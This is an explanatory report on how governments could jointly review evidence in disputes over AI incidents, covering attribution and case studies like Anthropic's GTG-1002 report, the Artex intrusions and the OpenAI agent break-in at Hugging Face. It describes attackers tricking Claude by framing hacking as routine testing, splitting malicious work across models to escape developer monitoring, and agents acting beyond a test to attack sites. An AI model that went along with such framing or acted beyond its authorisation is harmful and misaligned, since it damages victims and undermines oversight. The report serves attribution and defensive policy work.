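# Joint international review of evidence in disputes over AI incidents

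## What is a joint review of a disputed AI incident?

In a joint review of a disputed AI incident, governments that disagree about the incident examine the same evidence, either together or through an outside body they have all accepted. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A joint review may take place when one government blames another for harm involving an AI system and the other denies the charge. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, complicate such disputes. An agent can cause damage in one country while following instructions from a person in a second, using a model that a company runs in a third. Each of the three governments then holds a different part of the evidence.

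### Definitions of an AI incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the main frameworks still differed on whether harm that almost happened should count. Most public collections of incidents build on one of two definitions.

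One definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition includes deliberate misuse and harm from interactions between AI agents. It excludes near misses, which the paper classes as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a government found a foreign agent inside the controls of its power grid and removed it before anything failed,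 the event would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

The other definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event, to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record documented accusations without ruling on whether they are true. To decide whether a system is "implicated", they apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. For example, the editors record a near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault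 and shuts itself down.

This second definition excludes dangers that have not led to an event. An unexploited software weakness, or a model's error during testing, belongs to a separate category called "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called the definition "eventy" for this reason in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*.

The word "alleged" matters in a dispute between governments because a government can agree that an event belongs in the database while denying every accusation in the entry. If it calls the event an incident in the OECD's sense, it concedes that harm occurred and that an AI system led to it. Legal definitions differ too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act counts only serious harm that has occurred, while California's frontier AI law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before anyone is hurt.

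Neither definition covers the role of states. Nor does the OECD's reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Seven of its 29 items are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The country, the name of the system and the organisation that built or ran it are optional, and no item covers whether a government ordered or tolerated the act. This is reasonable in a form meant to help regulators learn from failures elsewhere, but it means a complete report can leave out the facts two governments would dispute.

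### Technical, legal and political attribution

Attribution means identifying who is behind an event. The Government of the Netherlands' *International law in cyberspace* distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution is a factual investigation into the possible perpetrators and how certain their identity is. Legal attribution is a victim state's decision to hold a particular state responsible for breaking international law. Political attribution is a policy decision to name a culprit, publicly or privately, without necessarily attaching legal consequences. The Dutch foreign minister sent the statement to parliament on 5 July 2019, according to *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, a page kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre in Tallinn.

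The findings can differ widely, as this invented case shows. A shipping broker in state B rents an AI agent from a company in state A and tells it to get a cargo through a port in state C as fast as possible. The agent comes across a password, enters the port's control system and rewrites the crane schedule. Two cranes collide, and the port closes for four days.

Investigators in C trace the commands to the company's servers in A, and the company's records tie the session to the broker's account in B. This technical attribution identifies a system and an operator, perhaps with near certainty, but does not establish whether any state was involved. If the records were less helpful, the investigators would have to compare the intruder's methods with those of known groups. That may get harder if intrusions run by AI agents come to resemble one another, as *Synthetic APTs* (2026) suggests.

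Legal attribution depends on who the broker is. If he is an on-duty officer in B's naval intelligence, his conduct is B's conduct. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) draws this from the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, the standard statement of the rules, and adds that it does not matter what carried out the individual action. B would therefore be responsible even if no human chose to touch the cranes. If the broker is a private person, B is responsible only if he acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if B later accepts the act as its own. The Dutch government describes the threshold for control as high, and money alone does not meet it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that in its *Nicaragua* judgment the International Court of Justice held that even financing, equipping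 and planning an operation and choosing its targets did not suffice.

The company is private, so its conduct is not in principle attributable to State A. But the Dutch government also recognises a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to act when it knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory to violate another state's rights. On this view, C can ask A to have the agent's servers shut down without first proving that any state was behind the collision. Not all governments accept that this duty binds them.

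Political attribution can come before the technical findings or long after them. C's government might blame B on television on the second day, before anyone has read the logs. Or it might have a near-certain technical finding and say nothing for months because it is waiting to sign a trade agreement.

Malik and colleagues divide the subject differently. They ask which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and they insist that answering one of these questions does not answer another. Their example is NotPetya, destructive software that hit Ukraine in 2017 and spread to some 65 countries. They treat a 2020 American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers as settling whose system it was, but find no public record of who authorised its spread beyond Ukraine. They worked only from published documents, so the order may well be in an archive that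 outsiders cannot see.

### What governments can dispute

The three governments could disagree about five things in the crane collision: whether it happened, whether AI was involved, whose system it was, whether the act was ordered, tolerated or accidental, and who is accountable for it.

A closed port is hard to deny, but many events are less visible. An early set of labels in the AI Incident Database covers 100 incidents, and for 44 of them the labels don't make clear whether harm occurred or was narrowly missed. Parties can also disagree about the size of an event. Sidhu and colleagues describe two unsolved problems: deciding when a single incident begins and ends, and deciding whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For example, B may claim that the forty intrusions C calls a campaign were unrelated faults.

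B could then admit the collision but deny that AI had anything to do with it, blaming a worn brake or a tired crane operator. Both parties may be partly right if, for example, the agent rewrote the schedule and the port's staff ignored the alarm. Perset and colleagues list six possible links between an AI system and an incident, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, and their form allows more than one to be chosen.

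Technical attribution can easily settle whose system it was only when one company builds the model, hosts it and keeps the records. If the broker had used an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone can run it outside the developer's control, the developer would have no record of the session, and "whose" could mean the developer, the person who modified the model or the person who ran it. Atherton and McGregor list developer and deployer separately in their entries and warn editors against guessing a developer from a system's style or popularity.

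Agents cause the most difficulty on the question of intent. In the same set of 100 labelled incidents, 72 count as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. Most are not disputes between states, so the figures are little guide to how often governments act on purpose, but they show that intent often stays unclear even when no foreign policy is at stake. An agent can select an unlawful way to carry out a user's lawful instruction, and legal tests fit this situation badly. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which concerns civilians who launch cyber operations in wartime, argues that the existing tests presuppose that humans make the operative decisions. Malik and colleagues add that a system working at machine speed may cause harm before its commander has any warning. There is also the middle case, in which B's officials knew what brokers were doing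 with such agents and let them continue. Such evidence is easy to overstate, and Atherton and McGregor caution that an account's origin, language or political sympathies do not establish state control.

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, they may still disagree about who is responsible. C may want compensation from B, the company, the broker or all three. National law on AI agents is also unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce concluded that English private law can generally deal with unintended AI harm, but it left open how liability works when an agent acts on its own over many steps or when several AI systems each contribute to the damage.

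Investigators cannot answer all five questions in the same way. Logs can show which account sent the commands to the cranes, but they are much less likely to show what B's officials knew, and they cannot show who ought to pay.

### Forms of review

The Dutch position is that a government that accuses another has no general obligation to show its evidence. On this view, evidence in the legal sense matters only once there are legal proceedings, and even then international law sets no fixed standard of proof, meaning how sure investigators must be before they state a finding. The burden grows with the gravity of the accusation and of the intended response, and it is heaviest for a state that wants to use force in self-defence. So C may blame B, and B may deny it, without either showing evidence. Most of what they do beyond that is a concession, and the usual forms can be ordered by how much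 each side concedes.

Notification has the smallest downside for C. C tells B and A what happened at the port and asks for an explanation or help, ideally over an incident channel, a standing line governments use to warn or question each other. Doing so reveals that C noticed the intrusion and roughly what it knows. B and A can no longer plead ignorance later, which matters legally wherever due diligence depends on what a state knew.

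In an exchange of evidence, C gives B port logs and B gives C the broker's records. Each government still chooses what to send and draws its own conclusions. Sending a log is risky because it can reveal which systems a government monitors and how well. The recipient also cannot tell what the sender held back.

Parallel investigations go a little further. Each government opens its own inquiry, and they agree to compare results. An inquiry is a formal investigation that establishes facts and may also assign blame. B must then officially investigate something it may have already denied, and produce findings that C can compare with its own.

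The governments can put a question to an outside expert, a person or laboratory they both trust, but they then give up control over the answer. The question may be narrow, such as whether the commands that moved the cranes came from this agent. Before the work starts, the governments must agree on the terms of reference, the document that sets out what investigators may ask, see and conclude. If the terms cover only the origin of the commands, the expert cannot report on whether B's navy employed the broker.

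In a joint review, investigators from both governments examine the same machines, interview the same witnesses and write one report. The joint team ranks above the outside expert in this order because each side opens its systems to its rival's officials. The ranking is debatable, since members of a joint team usually have a say in the report's text, and a government that fears the verdict more than the inspection might find the team easier to accept than the expert.

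A standing body exists before the dispute, with its own staff and rules. Governments that join one accept its investigators without knowing whose conduct those investigators will examine. If the founding agreement lets the body start work at one side's request, member governments also give up the right to refuse individual reviews.

Strictly speaking, only the outside expert, the joint team and the standing body carry out joint review. Notification involves no examination, and parallel investigators may each see only their own half of the evidence. An exchange comes close if both sides end up studying the same material. All of these forms face a practical problem in the port case, because the session records belong to a company in A, which is neither the accuser nor the accused. B and C could agree on a joint team and still be unable to get the most useful evidence.

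### Two rival expectations

A joint review may calm the dispute. The parties may drop accusations that the evidence refutes, tempers can cool while the review is under way, and a government may find it less humiliating to accept an expert's finding than a rival's accusation. If this is right, the parties should narrow their claims once findings appear and go on to argue about repairs, compensation and prevention.

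The opposite expectation is that review becomes a contest over who may judge. Governments would move from arguing about the cranes to arguing about the investigators' nationality, the terms of reference, access to servers and the standard of proof. Legitimacy would then be at stake, meaning the belief of governments and publics that a body has the right to judge and judges fairly. If this expectation is right, governments will attack the investigators more than the evidence, and each will accept the findings that favour it.

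Both patterns could appear in a single case, if the two sides agree on where the commands came from but argue as bitterly as before over what B knew. Selection is also a problem, because governments may consent to a review mostly when they already want a way out of the dispute. In that case, the review contributes little to the calm that follows. If a government accepts a finding against its own interest that it was free to reject, that is much better evidence that review calms disputes.

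## Which AI incidents have governments already disputed?

The clearest disputes so far concern hacking. China has denied responsibility for two sets of AI-run intrusions: an espionage campaign that the American company Anthropic reported in November 2025, and a wave of break-ins in autumn 2026 in which attackers used a tool called Artex. There was no such denial when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, or when an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government health portal. There is no public sign that the governments concerned examined the evidence together in any of the four cases.

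### Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. After a ten-day investigation, it announced in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had tried to break into about 30 organisations. *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (BNO News, 2025) reports that the attackers told Claude it was doing routine security testing and split the work into small steps that looked legitimate. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and organised stolen data, while the human operators stepped in a handful of times per attempt. Only a few attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords.

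Anthropic held the central evidence because the attackers worked through its service, though the victims presumably had their own logs. The company notified the victims and worked with authorities but did not name the victims publicly, so even simple facts are hard to check. For example, BNO News referred to roughly 30 organisations, whereas an Associated Press story in The Independent, *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*, referred to about 30 individuals who worked at such organisations.

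Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government backed a hacking campaign that used Claude. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the attribution "unfounded speculation". He also told the United States to stop using cybersecurity to slander China, although the accusation came from a private company. In the words that Fox Business quoted, Liu rejected the link to China but did not deny that the intrusions happened or that Claude played a part in them.

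That link was also the hardest part of Anthropic's account for outsiders to check. No independent agency had confirmed the link when Fox Business published its story. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of AI, praised Anthropic's transparency but asked how the company had learned of the attack, how it knew the attackers were Chinese-backed, and which agencies and companies they had targeted. Anthropic would find it hard to explain fully how it identified the group, because the explanation could teach future attackers what to hide.

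A reviewer would also have to examine Claude's part in the investigation. Claude had invented passwords during the attack, and Anthropic then used it to analyse much of the data. The findings may still be right, because people can check a model's output against the raw logs, but outsiders had no access to those logs.

Afterwards Anthropic expanded its detection systems and called for companies to share more information about threats. In the news reports from that month, neither the US nor the Chinese government offered to examine the records jointly.

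### The Artex intrusions

Artex is a penetration-testing framework, which is software for finding a computer system's weak points by breaking into it with the owner's permission. A user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan the steps and carry them out, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal* (2026). Artex connects to outside AI models, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, because it has none of its own.

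Attackers were using Artex by August. In South Korea, someone used it with Claude Code to attack the Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. In Japan, dozens of companies disclosed break-ins or data breaches within a few weeks, and investigators found that Artex had been used in some of them. In October, intruders broke into the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, an American supplier of IT management software, and tried to use it to get into customers' systems. The European Commission shut down two staff applications, one for personnel matters and one for medical claims, after an Artex attack, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX*. Later reports of break-ins at American agencies became the most politically sensitive part of the affair.

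Private companies held much of the evidence. The security arm of GMO Internet Group, a Japanese internet firm, found six servers that were attacking almost exclusively Japanese targets. The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026) reported that GMO gave its information to law enforcement but did not publish where the servers were or who ran them. Microsoft could see the ConnectWise attack because the intruders were trying to sign in to Microsoft 365, its office software. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reported that the FBI analysed copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models on them, with DeepSeek's Flash family by far the most common.

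The choice of a Chinese model is weak evidence about the attackers' nationality. The FBI attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against such use, which would appeal to criminals anywhere. But the choice does affect who could supply further evidence. If the attackers used DeepSeek's own online service, some session records may be in China, where only Chinese authorities could compel the company to produce them. If they ran the model on their own machines, DeepSeek may have no records at all.

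The closest thing to a joint investigation took place in Japan. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the country's responses to computer security incidents, began investigating with foreign cybersecurity firms in early October. By 14 November it had found about 1,000 servers that had probably served as bases for AI-driven attacks, and it was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools such as Artex, and one contained traces of a programming tool from Anthropic. The Japanese news agency Kyodo called the investigation international in its Straits Times story, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, but the foreign partners it mentioned were companies. No accused government took part, and the published findings did not identify who operated the servers. The probe was therefore not a joint review of a dispute between states, although it could have supplied useful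 evidence for one.

Most of the evidence went from companies to police and national agencies. The FBI also published technical signs that defenders can use to recognise an Artex attack, and asked anyone with information to come forward. Chinese investigators could read that material, but there is no public sign that any government gave them the underlying logs.

Published accounts of the ConnectWise break-in do not match. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the FBI warned that the break-in had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. Microsoft gave the same figure for the environments that the intruders tried to sign in to, and cautioned that a successful sign-in did not prove that anyone had taken data. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that Huntress, a security firm, identified at least 162 compromised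 environments. Loose paraphrase may explain part of the gap, but a government that wanted to discredit the accusation could start by pointing to these differences.

### Who blamed China for the Artex attacks

Companies publicly blamed Chinese groups, but American agencies refrained from doing so. On 21 October Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, its name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. On 25 November it said state-sponsored and profit-seeking groups were using Artex, and named several linked to China and North Korea. One was Salt Typhoon, which the White House had connected in 2024 to break-ins at eight or more American telecommunications companies. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine.

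ConnectWise accepted Microsoft's conclusion, but ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, based this on Microsoft's analysis as well as on evidence available to his company (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). His agreement is therefore only partly independent support. Microsoft also had some interest in the outcome, since the attack ran through its software, and it stressed that no flaw in its products was to blame.

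CrowdStrike was more cautious about the attacks on South Korean banks. It judged with "moderate" confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker, ABC Color reported in *China niega conocer ciberataque a bancos surcoreanos y pide cooperación en ciberseguridad* (2026). It based this on the Chinese-made tool, the attacker's use of large language models and messages in Chinese that appeared during the campaign. A Chinese speaker may not live in China or work for its government, and the FBI described the bank attacks as financially motivated.

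Officials who spoke on the record went less far than the companies:

- On 20 October Toshiharu Furukawa, Japan's cybersecurity minister, said only that the government was analysing whether there had been malicious use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks*.
- On 13 November the FBI warned that various hackers were using Artex against government bodies and businesses. It did not publicly connect the tool to the reported break-ins at American agencies or attribute those break-ins to China.
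- On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American civilian networks, confirmed that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools of this kind, some of them at federal agencies. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* noted that CISA gave neither the number of incidents nor the names of the agencies. It did not blame a country.

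On 4 December The New York Times reported, citing unnamed US officials, that hackers linked to China had most likely carried out three intrusions into US agencies. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*, the officials had become "more confident" of this. The intrusions affected an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse openly available information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and the Agriculture Department. A US official told the Associated Press that the breach of the CIA system had involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved the problem. The seriousness of the other two breaches remained unclear. By that evening neither the three agencies nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

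Other outlets quickly repeated the story with slightly different degrees of certainty. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, described hackers whom officials "suspected", while IANS wrote "most likely". All these versions rely on the New York Times' conversations with officials, so they don't independently confirm the story.

Microsoft's public findings do not establish that a group on its list broke into the CIA's system, as Gulf News pointed out in *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*. The use of Artex does not identify the attacker either. Researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex consoles exposed on the internet by early November, and South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with Artex. ThreatBook, a Chinese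 security company, claimed ownership of the tool in November and began to sell a commercial version, but Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

There are still reasons to take the suspicion seriously. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the Times that China's security services have a long list of targets and are often among the first hackers to use a new tool that works. This makes Chinese involvement more plausible, though the same argument would apply to almost any unexplained intrusion at an American agency. The officials may also have evidence they cannot publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials' confidence rests on intercepted messages or on a resemblance to earlier attacks.

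### China's denial and the response

On 8 October, Artex's developer removed the original code from GitHub after South Korea linked the tool to the bank attacks. The developer acknowledged that "bad actors" had misused the software, said this was contrary to the project's purpose, and stopped updating the tool. The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about CrowdStrike's report, said she did not know the specific situation. She added that China opposes hacking and is even more opposed to false information spread for political purposes.

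*Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*, a short article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, left out her remark about not knowing the situation and presented her answer as a dismissal of the report. The difference matters for any later review because a government that says it doesn't know the situation can still agree to look at the evidence without contradicting itself, while agreeing would be riskier after a flat denial.

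When Microsoft blamed Storm-0940 two weeks later, the Chinese embassy in Washington again rejected what it called smears "under the excuse of cybersecurity issues". Its reply to the Times story in December closely followed Mao's wording from October. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, repeated that China fights hacking in accordance with the law and opposes politically motivated disinformation, and that countries should cooperate and write new international rules. Chinese officials thus gave the same answer about a bank robbery by a Chinese-speaking hacker and alleged espionage against the CIA, without addressing any of the technical findings in either case.

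China's call for cooperation on future rules was the closest either side came to proposing joint action. The published statements contain no offer to help trace the servers or question a suspect, and the United States did not publicly ask for such help. News reports from early December mention no use of the incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up in September.

President Trump played down the reported break-ins. Before a November summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us", adding that he thought the Americans were better at it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the break-ins "a call to action" and wanted the government to rebuild CISA after its job cuts. So the American argument after the December story was largely about domestic defences.

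Trump's remark suggests one reason governments may not want a joint review of espionage. If both sides spy, each has reason to keep foreign investigators away from its methods, and a finding against one would invite questions about the other. The remark also makes the mild reaction hard to interpret. The dispute stayed fairly calm without shared evidence, possibly because neither government wanted to treat spying as a crisis. An attack that closed a port or killed patients might produce a very different response.

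### Incidents that no government denied

In the spring of 2026, an American analyst's use of a chatbot nearly led to a confrontation at sea. CNN reported that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Global Times's retelling, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review revealed the mistake.

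The American military held nearly all the evidence, including the intercepts, the report and possibly the analyst's exchange with the chatbot. CNN's sources said the intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", but CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Global Times cited no official American admission or denial, so the case is best described as undisputed. The Global Times account does not indicate that Washington showed Beijing the report or explained how the error had passed American checks.

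Since nobody boarded the ship, this would probably count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions and a near harm in the AI Incident Database. It could still have become a serious dispute if the boarding had gone ahead. China would have wanted to know who ordered it and why, and to answer honestly, the United States would have had to reveal that it had intercepted information about the ship's cargo.

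The Chinese commentary in Global Times was restrained. Shen Yi, director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for managing crises. He argued that the two countries could develop ways to stop technical failures from escalating without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the older intelligence practice of checking a claim against several sources. Both proposals aim to prevent future mistakes, and neither man, as quoted, asked to see the American records of this one.

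Australia's complaint was against a foreign company. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only after a delay, and the matter reached a parliamentary hearing. Parliament can question the company publicly at a hearing, but that is not a joint review with the government of the country where the developer is based.

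Investigators can also be unsure whom to ask when agents act without hostile orders. Euronews reported in *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites* (1 October 2026) that researchers could not confidently name those responsible for the attempts, although the evidence pointed to agents from Google and OpenAI. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models, OpenAI itself concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Such an admission can establish whose system acted far sooner than an outside investigation could, but only if the developer has the records and is willing to disclose what they contain.

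## What traces does an AI incident leave, and what do they prove?

An AI incident can leave six kinds of evidence: network records, files and tools on the victim's machines, the developer's account and billing records, the agent's transcripts, model identifiers, and material that intelligence agencies collect. This evidence can often show that an intrusion happened and which system carried it out, but rarely whether a government ordered it. The table describes what is typical for each kind, though how long the evidence actually lasts depends on the holder's settings and on how soon someone copies it.

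| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How someone could fake it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network records | The victim, internet providers, hosting companies | Until the holder's system overwrites them | By routing the attack through someone else's computer | Whether the event happened, and where its last step came from |
| Files and tools | The victim, or whoever finds the attacker's server | Until someone deletes them or rebuilds the machine | By planting foreign-language comments or a rival's software | Whether the event happened, and sometimes whether AI was involved |
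| Account and billing records | The model's developer or a cloud company | As long as company policy or the law requires | By using a stolen or resold account | Whether AI was involved, and whose account it was |
| Transcripts (logs of an agent's actions and often its reasoning) | The developer or whoever runs the agent | Varies widely; an operator may keep none | By editing the log or giving the agent a false story | What the agent did, and whether that matched its instructions |
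| Model identifiers | The developer and the services the agent contacts | As long as the logs that contain them | By copying another system's label | Which model it was, but not who was using it |
| Intelligence | The agency that collected it | Potentially decades, but usually in secret | By staging a conversation or feeding an informant lies | Possibly whether a government ordered the act |

### Evidence on the victim's side

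In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company had worked out that AI agents were behind the attack. It had also worked out the order of the attack and which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. The company did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model.

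Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to a company timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). To reconstruct them, it needed logs from a machine that someone else was renting from a cloud provider. The agents had taken over that machine and attacked from there, so an investigator with only network addresses might have blamed the person renting it. Hugging Face copied some of the agents' logs from the machine while fighting off the intrusion. If the machine had been in a rival country, investigators might have needed that country's help to get the logs.

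Repairs can destroy evidence too. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI reinstalled its own. That is sensible for a company under attack, but reviewers who arrive later have to rely on whatever the company saved.

Automated attacks can be easy to notice. In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response unit, Mandiant, reported that the attack tools then in use "trade stealth for velocity". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), these tools leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as they and the models behind them improve.

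But plentiful traces may not identify anyone. Google's main example was exploit_agent, its name for a system it found on a server the attacker had left open to the internet. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and attacked sites that might not have installed it. The server also held stolen data, and comments in the code were in Russian. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google named no group or state. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* says the comments might come from the person who wrote the tool, the person who used it, or both. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that Google did not explicitly connect the stolen data to any particular attack the system had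 written.

The server also contained scripts that removed backdoors left by other intruders. A second attacker can therefore erase evidence of the first, and a victim that finds only one set of tools may blame the wrong party for all the damage.

Older methods of linking attacks may also stop working. Analysts connected Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malicious software, partly because they shared code. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect the telltale patterns of AI agents to be harder to establish and shorter-lived. They cite a program that Google found in 2025, which contained an instruction for a language model to rewrite the program's entire code every hour. If attackers generate new code for each operation, investigators will have less shared code with which to connect one attack to another.

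### Evidence on the developer's side

A developer can see how its model was used across all of an attack's targets, while a single target sees only its own part of the attack. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity on its service, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025).

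However, account records do not prove who used the account. Criminals steal access to AI models and resell it through underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers". TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* lists advertised prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge. In one theft, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the owner cancelled the credentials. If an attack came from an account belonging to B's transport ministry, B could plausibly reply that someone had stolen the password. Investigators would then want to know where the user logged in from, who paid, and whether the ministry had complained about its bill.

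Attackers can also divide the work between models so that no developer sees the whole operation. Hackers who attacked the Mexican government used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between two models. They succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they used the models separately. Each request may look harmless to the company that receives it, so a review would have to combine records from several companies, perhaps in several countries.

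Attackers can avoid leaving records with a developer by running an open-weight model privately. This used to mean using a weaker model, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in April 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.1 outscored a closed Claude model on a test of analysing software weaknesses. If investigators identify such a model, or a public attack tool such as Artex, they can narrow the suspects only to people who could download it.

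Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend giving agents that deal with power grids and other critical infrastructure a lasting digital identity that others can verify. A port could then tell at once which registered agent had changed its crane schedule. A hostile operator could send an agent without an identity, so the scheme would be most useful for tracing accidents caused by law-abiding firms' agents.

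### Why rerunning the model may not settle the matter

Investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident by giving the model the same instructions again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs can diverge after a sentence. An agent takes thousands of steps, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. The websites it visited may have changed since, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model.

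In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents were also reacting to one another's messages. The outside investigators couldn't rerun the main model anyway, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

Reruns can still show what a model tends to do, but not what happened during the incident. If the model broke its instructions in 30 of 100 fresh trials, an operator's claim that the original attack was an accident would become more believable.

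### How much one clue should count

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if the accused were guilty with how often it would turn up anyway.

Suppose investigators start with a probability of 0.30 that state X carried out an intrusion. They then find a tool that appears in 90 per cent of X's operations. This sounds damning, but the tool also appears in 60 per cent of operations by everyone else. The probability that X did it, given the tool, is:

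P(X | tool) = (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

So the tool raises the probability only from 0.30 to about 0.39. The figures are invented, but real investigators increasingly face this problem. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported after another round of Google's research that defenders can assume all attackers now use AI in some way. If so, evidence that an attacker used AI does not help investigators tell suspects apart.

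A developer then finds account records that are ten times more likely to exist if X did it than if someone else did. A probability of 0.39 equals odds of about 0.64 to 1, and multiplying by ten gives 6.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.87. Multiplying is valid only if the two clues are independent. If an impostor planted both, the investigators have counted one clue twice.

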